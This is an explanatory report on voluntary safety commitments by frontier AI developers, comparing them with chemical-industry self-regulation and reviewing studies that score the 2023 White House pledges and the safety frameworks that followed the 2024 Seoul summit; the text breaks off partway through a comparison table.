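# Industry coalitions and public safety commitments by AI developers

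## Why rival AI companies make joint safety promises

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made a series of public promises about safety, many of them jointly with their closest competitors. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. The commitment was voluntary, meaning that no law required the companies to make it or keep it. Some of them already tested their models this way, so it is unclear what the promise changed. It may have led a company to test a model it would otherwise have released untested, or the companies may only have written down what they were already doing, at a time when Congress was discussing legislation.

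Only a few developers are involved. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google builds its Gemini models at its laboratory Google DeepMind, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) trains its own models, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok. These five are frontier developers, which means they train frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell computing capacity to some of the developers and own stakes in some, sign many of the same texts. All these companies compete for customers, researchers and chips, so it is not obvious why they make safety promises together.

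### What a promise can look like

The simplest form of safety commitment is a company's own policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which capabilities it regards as dangerous and which safeguards each one calls for. The company can write and revise it alone. In a joint text, several firms sign the same wording, as twenty technology companies did in February 2024 with an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. Rivals can also found a standing body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, or make their pledge to a government, as they did in July 2023. Some commitments combine these forms, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, which is both a joint text and a pledge to a government.

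The state does not enforce any of these arrangements. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, takes the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' scaling policies and the 2023 commitments as its reference cases of industry self-regulation. It finds that they are enforced through reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. The paper also rates some mechanisms as blocked under pure self-regulation because they need a trusted outside party to vouch for the result. It acknowledges that this rating is partly a matter of definition. The rating might rise if the industry set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors.

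### One firm's accident, every firm's problem

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King argue that the reputation shared by firms in an industry is a commons, like a fishery where each boat that overfishes leaves less for everybody. Firms share a reputation because customers, regulators and journalists mostly can't judge each firm on its own record, so they judge the industry. Barnett and King cite earlier findings on product recalls. When one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares fell by 1 percent, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had issued the recall. In these cases, the shared damage was larger than any gain to rivals from picking up customers.

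Rival companies have a shared interest in safety because an accident at one can damage the reputation of all. In 1979, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania turned the public against every nuclear operator in the country. The utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose founding chairman described each plant operator as a hostage of all the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) extends the argument to frontier AI. Many experts expect AI accidents to be rare, catastrophic and heavily covered, and because the public is already pessimistic about AI, an accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. The argument rests on an analogy, but it is plausible because few voters could say how one chatbot maker's precautions differ from another's.

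AI companies' joint safety promises fit a pattern that Jennifer Nash describes in the environmental codes of American trade associations. She writes that such codes have emerged only in industries that citizens and government regard as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe.

### Keeping a law away

A joint promise may also make a stricter law less likely. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tough regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had found the effect only when nearly all companies joined. If that is right, a firm that wants to avoid a law has a reason to persuade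 its competitors to join, including the ones it doesn't trust.

The evidence is contested, though. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In the first, participants who read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste supported bottle-deposit laws about as much as those who had not. The second used Walmart's own marketing material about insecticides that harm bees, a subject on which opinion should be easy to shift. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. The material seems to have had two opposing effects. Participants thought the problem was already being fixed, which lowered support for a law, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose one, which raised it. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment, in which a whole industry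 acts, they found no effect in the full sample and an effect of under two points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the message.

So the common complaint that voluntary promises reduce public demand for laws looks weak. But Kim and colleagues tested only the general public, and they acknowledge that their results reveal little about whether a voluntary effort makes a company more credible when it lobbies regulators directly. Their results therefore don't contradict what Malhotra and colleagues found about officials. If joint promises do hold off AI legislation, they probably do so by influencing legislators and their staff.

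### Joining for the label

When firms share a reputation, each has a reason to want the industry to behave well, but also a reason to free ride by leaving the effort to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names two further problems. The first is adverse selection, in which the firms with the most to hide have the most to gain from joining if anyone can join. The second is moral hazard, in which a firm does less than it promised after joining because nobody can see what it does.

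King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe the effect of a common industry standard as a smoke screen. Without one, firms respond to public pressure in different ways, which helps outsiders tell careful firms from careless ones. A common standard makes them look alike. It also gives members some protection after an accident, because they can cite their membership as evidence that they followed accepted practice.

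Competitors often can't punish coalition members that cheat. Antitrust law forbids them to agree to limit output, quality or competition, and it also restricts how far a trade association may penalise its members. Some scholars answer that penalties matter less than economists think. They argue that chief executives who lag behind will feel embarrassed in front of their peers, and that firms will absorb new norms and copy good practice from each other because some of it is profitable. The American chemical industry came close to testing whether these influences are enough.

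### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In the United States, 30 percent of the public had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry in 1980, but only 14 percent did in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes, and made it a condition of membership. The codes contained over 100 management practices but no targets. The pollution code called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which King and Lenox point out a firm could have met by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded itself once a year. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

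King and Lenox wanted to know whether members cleaned up faster than non-members. They could find out because federal law had required plants since 1987 to report their toxic releases. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 firms were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated for every year and sector how much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

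relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A firm counted as improving if this figure, averaged over its plants, fell from one year to the next. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in the firm-level comparison, and it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for all differences between firms that stayed constant over time. That second test had little data, since it could use only the firms that joined or left during the period. The results suggest that members improved no faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly.

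Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to belong to the programme, as adverse selection predicts, though King and Lenox allow that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate hardly changed. One possible reason is that the programme drew outside attention to the firms that had stayed out.

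Barnett and King measured something else, namely what one firm's accident cost the others. They collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 in which somebody was hurt or died, leaving out Bhopal itself, and followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each. For every firm they compared the actual movement with the one that its usual relation to the stock market would predict:

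abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b describe how the firm's shares had moved with the market over roughly the previous 250 trading days. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the value of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent, and after the programme began it was negligible.

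The change could also reflect people forgetting Bhopal, but Barnett and King tested for that with a measure of the time since the disaster, and it explained nothing further. Their better evidence comes from comparing accidents at members and non-members of the association. In their estimate with controls for each year, an accident at a member had hurt other firms by about 1.2 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member, and this extra penalty disappeared under Responsible Care. Members contained the damage from their own accidents, which benefited every firm in the industry, including free riders, but they got no special protection from accidents at other firms.

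### How both results can be true

The two studies are compatible because a safety programme can benefit its members without making plants safer. King and Lenox measured plants' emissions, while Barnett and King measured how much investors expected an accident elsewhere to cost a firm. A programme whose members communicate well with the public can lower that expected cost without reducing emissions. Outreach was the first element of Responsible Care. Firms gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer harboured his old fears. Someone like him may see the next spill as a problem at one plant rather than a sign of hidden danger everywhere. Barnett and King propose this mechanism but did not measure the communication itself. King and Lenox had already raised the possibility that a trade association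 "can protect its members by working to influence perception rather than the problem itself".

A less cynical explanation is that members may have become safer in a way that pollution figures don't show. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69 percent. A second method gave only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction. Pollution, however, got worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimate that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants of non-members. This roughly fits the theory of a shared reputation, since an explosion makes the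 news and hurts every firm in the industry, while a slow leak usually doesn't.

In 2005 the association made certification by outside auditors compulsory. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

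INPO, the nuclear industry body, is the usual counterexample, but it had a regulator behind it. According to King and Lenox, it twice passed its own assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the commission. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* King concludes that effective programmes combine impartial checks with an outside threat, from campaigners or the law. Audits probably achieve little if nobody acts on the findings. INPO also had few members, and regulation softened the competition between them. Frontier AI has even fewer firms, which should help, but the fierce competition between them is likely to make self-regulation harder.

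### Reassurance and risk management

Reassurance is communication that lowers public or political concern, whether or not the risk has changed. Risk management is action, such as testing, safeguards, delay or withdrawal, that changes how likely or severe a harm is. Both definitions are based on effects, so applying them doesn't require guessing what executives believe.

The same act can reduce a risk and reassure the public. Suppose a developer lets outside experts test a model, learns that it can help with serious cyberattacks, and holds it back until the safeguards work. That reduces a risk, and if the developer publishes what happened, people will have good reason to worry less. Now suppose the developer instead releases the model on schedule after the same test results and announces that outside experts tested it. The press release could be nearly identical, even though the developer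 did not reduce the risk.

1. What exactly does the company promise? Responsible Care prescribed activities and left the results open. A promise to test a model is likewise much weaker than a promise not to release one that fails.
2. Who can check it? King and Lenox could do their study because the law made plants report their releases, and they remark that in many industries such a study would be almost impossible. An AI developer holds most of the evidence about its training runs and internal tests itself.
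3. What follows a breach? The answer might be a fine, a regulator's visit, expulsion, a bad week in the press, or nothing. It also matters who decides that a breach has occurred, because a company that can reinterpret its own promise may never break it.
4. What did the company do that it would not have done anyway? This is the hardest. Emissions fell across the whole chemical industry, so a member could truthfully have reported large cuts that the programme had done nothing to cause. Researchers caught this because more than a thousand non-members were there for comparison. With a handful of frontier developers, most of which sign the same texts, no such comparison group exists. The best available evidence is conduct that costs the company something, such as a postponed release or a sale it turned down, together with some sign that the promise was the reason.

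## The 2023 White House commitments and how far they were kept

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments brokered by the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI never appeared on the public list. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, it isn't clear whether the White House asked the company to sign.

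ChatGPT was still a novelty in 2023 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), and Elon Musk had called for a moratorium on advanced AI development. Congress had passed no law regulating these systems. In January, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In May, President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and two months later all four companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments.

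The administration presented the commitments as "an important bridge to government action", not a substitute for law, and announced that it was drafting an executive order, in its fact sheet for the September signing, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Inflection, one of the signatories, called the announcement a "small but positive first step", according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*.

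### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the July 2023 commitments and groups them under safety, security and trust.

Under the heading of safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, or attack them on purpose to find out what harm they can do, with independent experts doing part of the work. The testers were to check whether a model makes it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, helps with cyberattacks, can copy itself, or is biased, and what it can do when connected to tools and physical systems. The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for this purpose. Four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month.

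The main security promise concerned model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's safeguards. The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, store the weights in a suitably secure environment, and run a programme to detect insiders who might leak or steal them. They also promised bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report flaws.

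The four commitments under trust were to develop watermarks or other ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on each significant new model, research societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

Most of these promises have the same gap as the codes of Responsible Care. The companies agreed to test whether a model helps with weapons, but not to withhold it if it does, and the text sets no level of danger that would require them to delay a release. A company could have found a serious danger, reported it, released the model anyway and still argued that it had kept all eight commitments.

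### Which models the promises covered

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This limit applies to five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reporting. When the companies signed, these five commitments therefore did not cover any product already on the market.

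The word "current" could mean as of July 2023 or as of each new model's release. On the first reading, the limit matters less each year, because new flagship models soon overtake GPT-4. On the second, a company never has to test a new model that only matches a rival's best. The list of examples favours the first reading, but the White House did not say which it meant.

In September the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the clause to cover models more powerful than the best one the signing company had produced so far. The change was probably necessary, since a firm like Adobe or Salesforce might never build anything stronger than GPT-4 and would have had almost no obligations under the old wording. But the September text also loosened the obligations. Companies had to cover the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to test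 models and share information only in a manner consistent with their contracts. Companies write their own contracts, so a signatory could in principle agree to confidentiality terms that excuse it from sharing information.

The September fact sheet omits all of these limits. In it, the companies commit to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their ...", which sounds like all their systems and is more reassuring than the full text justifies. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noticed the same gap in July, when it quoted the promise and then referred readers to the accompanying document, which contains the scope clause.

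### Scoring sixteen companies

The White House created no mechanism to check whether the companies kept their promises. The fullest attempt to check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the commitments' wording. The three indicators for weight security, for instance, are whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its model weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. Applying all 30 indicators to 16 companies required 480 judgements.

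Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected model reports, policies and blog posts by hand, then ran an automated web search for every pair of company and indicator to find what they had missed. Two of the researchers scored each pair independently and had to supply a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

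A company's score is the share of indicators it meets:

score = indicators met ÷ 30 × 100

OpenAI scored highest in the paper, with 25 of 30 points, or 83.3 percent. It received 3 of 3 points for red-teaming, 4 of 4 for information sharing, 2 of 3 for model weight security, 2 of 2 for outside reporting of flaws, 4 of 4 for watermarking, 5 of 7 for public reporting, 3 of 4 for research on societal risks and 2 of 3 for addressing society's greatest challenges. Apple scored lowest, with 4 points, or 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

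Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues write in their text that Anthropic and Microsoft tied with OpenAI at 83.3 percent, but their tables show 24 points (80 percent) for Anthropic and 22 (73 percent) for Microsoft. The tables are probably right, because only their numbers produce the reported average of 74.4 percent for the leading six companies. The overall average is 52 percent in the text, but the points in the tables add up to 256 out of 480, or 53 percent. By either figure, companies had published evidence for about half of what they promised.

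| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Weight security | 3 | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

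The 92 percent score for watermarking overstates the industry's performance, because most of the companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images and the researchers gave them full marks by default. Anthropic got 4 of its 24 points this way. The seven companies that did make such models averaged 83.9 percent, still the best result for any commitment, and many of them followed a technical standard that the industry had developed together.

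The scores for information sharing also overstate how much the companies share. All 16 got a point for belonging to a forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because only they had signed agreements that let the institute examine their models directly.

### The weakest result

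The table gives two averages for weight security because Wang and colleagues scored Palantir in two ways. In their tables, they give it all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. In the abstract and running text, they count it as zero. With Palantir at zero, the companies have 8 of 48 possible points (17 percent), and eleven have none. With the default points, they have 11 of 48 (23 percent), and ten have none. The first average is fairer because it leaves out points that no company earned.

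No company earned all three points. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against insider threats. OpenAI described a tool that controls which employees can access sensitive resources, including model weights. Google and Amazon got one point each, and Meta got none.

The low score on weight security may matter more than the others. A company can't recall stolen weights the way it can correct a flawed model report, and a thief can remove the safeguards trained into the model. Companies also have the best excuse for silence here, since describing their defences in detail may help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed something without putting their weights at risk. For example, saying that an insider-threat programme exists reveals very little about how to get past it.

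### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and the company may still have acted. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got a zero for internal red-teaming, because nothing it published showed that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Apple also got a zero for internal red-teaming for this reason.

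The companies had not promised to publish their security arrangements, so a zero for weight security is weak evidence of a broken promise. But in both versions of the text, the signatories did commit to "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures" in their reports on new models. A company that said nothing about how it had tested a model within scope therefore fell short of the commitment, even if the testing was excellent. Six companies got no points for red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every danger on the list.

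A point does not prove that the promise changed anything, because the automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before anyone signed. Salesforce got its point for protecting children because of a task force, for which the researchers cite a source from 2019. Meta got the same point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because a promise to "protect children" sets no standard for judging a company's overall conduct.

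Some signs suggest that the commitments had an effect. FedScoop notes that Google in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024 published updates on how they were meeting them, and suggests that the pledge at least pushed companies to report their progress. In the summer of 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories for an account, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report flaws. This evidence comes largely from the companies themselves. Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute, a policy group in Washington, told FedScoop that the promises were not "game-changing commitments".

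### Did belonging to the Frontier Model Forum help?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 percent, compared with 39.0 percent for the other ten companies. One possible explanation is that membership makes companies behave better.

A small part of the gap comes from the scoring. The researchers gave all six members the points for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, largely because of the membership itself. Without those two points, the members' average would fall to 67.8 percent, still far ahead of the rest.

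The larger problem is that membership correlates with nearly every other factor that could raise a score. All six members signed in July 2023, all are large or very well funded, and all train general-purpose models of the kind the commitments were written for. Palantir and Salesforce, by contrast, mostly sell other things. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first signatories' businesses.

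The exceptions are too few to separate these explanations. Inflection signed in July 2023 but stayed outside the forum and scored 37 percent, so signing early was not enough for a high score. But Inflection was also much smaller than Google or Microsoft. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, scored lowest, so size was not enough either, but Apple signed a year later than the first group. No late signatory belonged to the forum, so nobody can check whether membership would have made up for signing late.

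Amazon and Meta could have provided a better test, because they joined the forum only in May 2024. If they had been scored before and after joining, and their scores had risen faster than those of companies that stayed outside, that would have been some evidence that membership matters. But Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if companies that already published a lot about safety were more willing to join, or more welcome. That would be the reverse of the adverse selection in Responsible Care.

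### What the researchers recommend

Wang and colleagues think future commitments should be precise, stating the goal and what evidence would show it had been met. A promise to red-team, for example, would specify how much testing is enough. They also want commitments to fit the company. It makes little sense to ask a firm that hardly develops models to guard its weights, and a uniform text lets such a firm sign without having to do anything more. They point to the 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because the two companies run different platforms.

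The researchers' last recommendation is that outsiders should be able to verify what companies do. Each signatory might, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did for each commitment and what it would have done without that commitment. Anthropic already runs a web page that matches its actions to its various promises, and the researchers praise the page without endorsing its contents. Self-reporting alone would not be enough, though, because a company that judges its own compliance will tend to interpret a commitment in a way it already satisfies. Meta, for instance, claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, which the researchers counted only as public reporting.

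These proposals would make broken promises easier to detect but would not penalize them. The audits in Responsible Care suggest that detection alone may not be enough.

### After the change of administration

Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned part of the voluntary regime into law. It built on the companies' commitments and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, aimed to remove regulations it regarded as obstacles to AI, though Paul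 Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* notes that it also planned to build up AI evaluations.

The repeal did not cancel the commitments, which were the companies' own promises and not part of the order. The signatories had written that they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the repeal did not meet that condition. However, the administration that had requested the commitments had left office and could no longer follow up on them.

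Between the election and the inauguration, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements that did not answer the question. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump, and IBM argued against mandatory outside audits. FedScoop published no reply from the other seven.

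The three clearest assurances came from companies that had scored 50 percent or less, while Anthropic and Microsoft, which said nothing, were among the top four. These assurances were therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a company had published. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of these areas. Trivedi expected less pressure on them to disclose what they were doing. The scores can't show which of them was right, because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three weeks before Trump took office.

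## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks that followed

On 21 May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Under the White House commitments that preceded them, a company could still release a model after finding a serious danger in it.

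All seven original White House signatories signed again, as did Cohere and IBM. The other seven initial signatories were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and xAI from the United States. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia) joined later.

### What the companies promised

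AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, repeats nearly all the White House commitments in one long sentence, and most of the rest is new. Each company was to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, due in France in February 2025. The framework had to include thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, an explanation of how the company chose those thresholds, examples, and a description of what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

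The commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company can't avoid them by releasing a model that only equals a rival's best. The July 2023 wording had allowed this.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Governments contribute "as appropriate", and companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. Companies may keep details from the public if disclosure would reveal too much sensitive commercial information. They may also change their approach, provided they publish their reasons. A company could therefore comply by setting a threshold so high that none of its models ever reaches it, and the text gives nobody the authority to object.

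There were already reasons to doubt that developers would follow through. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test their systems before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who wrote a report on AI safety for the Seoul summit, welcomed the commitments made there but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

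### From a dangerous ability to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three dangerous capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI systems without human researchers. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at Critical could create an unprecedented one. For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

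OpenAI then tests the model. A weak test is dangerous because a model that fails with poor tools or instructions may succeed with better ones. The result determines which safeguards OpenAI needs. If the model reaches the High level, they must be in place before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, because someone could steal the model or an employee could misuse it before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out.

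In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that a model called Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. This was a cautious way to apply a threshold, because OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model had crossed it. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began a limited release, reserving the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI could therefore release a model even at its highest threshold if management judged the safeguards sufficient, and outsiders mostly had to trust that judgment.

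### Who met the deadline

The deadline for publishing was the French summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google's first version came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, according to the version history on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. The promise to publish therefore required nothing new of these three companies. Naver published its framework a few weeks after Seoul. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in the last days before Paris, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August.

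Nine of the original sixteen signatories published frameworks on time, and one published late. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, mentions IBM and Samsung separately. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its own devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu published no framework. Of the four companies that signed later, Magic and Nvidia have frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax do not.

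The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, examined what the frameworks contained as well as whether they existed. Nine days after the summit opened, it reported that most signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, which had published its framework on time.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve published policies on nine elements, three of which correspond closely to what was new in the Seoul commitments. Nine policies have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting a release, and eight have conditions for halting development. Of the twenty companies that eventually signed the commitments, only six had published a policy with all three elements by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count may be slightly harsh, because the Seoul text also allows companies to define thresholds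 by estimated risk or by the strength of their safeguards.

However, METR recorded only whether a framework includes an element, and including one can mean little. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework that omitted them. METR still counts the final framework among the nine with thresholds, presumably because it sets other numerical benchmarks.

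### Grading the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how much the twelve documents commit the companies to. They work at or with SaferAI, a French non-profit, and derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion, for instance, is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention, 50 percent if it covers it moderately well, and 100 percent if it could hardly do better. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions, which count equally:

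overall score = (risk identification + risk analysis + risk treatment + risk governance) ÷ 4

Anthropic came first with about 34 percent, the average of its four scores (26, 21, 41 and 49). OpenAI got 33. G42 came third with 24, though the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. Meta got 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and Nvidia 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18.

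The criteria behind these low scores describe what industries with decades of practice do, and some of it may not yet be possible for AI, where nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A better comparison is with what rivals already do. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 51 percent, nearly three times the median. In risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75 percent, while the median is 20 percent. Only Anthropic had documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. Immature science doesn't easily explain these gaps, since any company could already appoint a risk officer.

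Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, although the signatories had promised in Seoul to explain any changes to their approach. The documents change often; METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

The AI Safety Index is broader, since it grades companies on what they do as well as what they have written. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, publishes it about twice a year. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, then graded each company in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators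 as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades in each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
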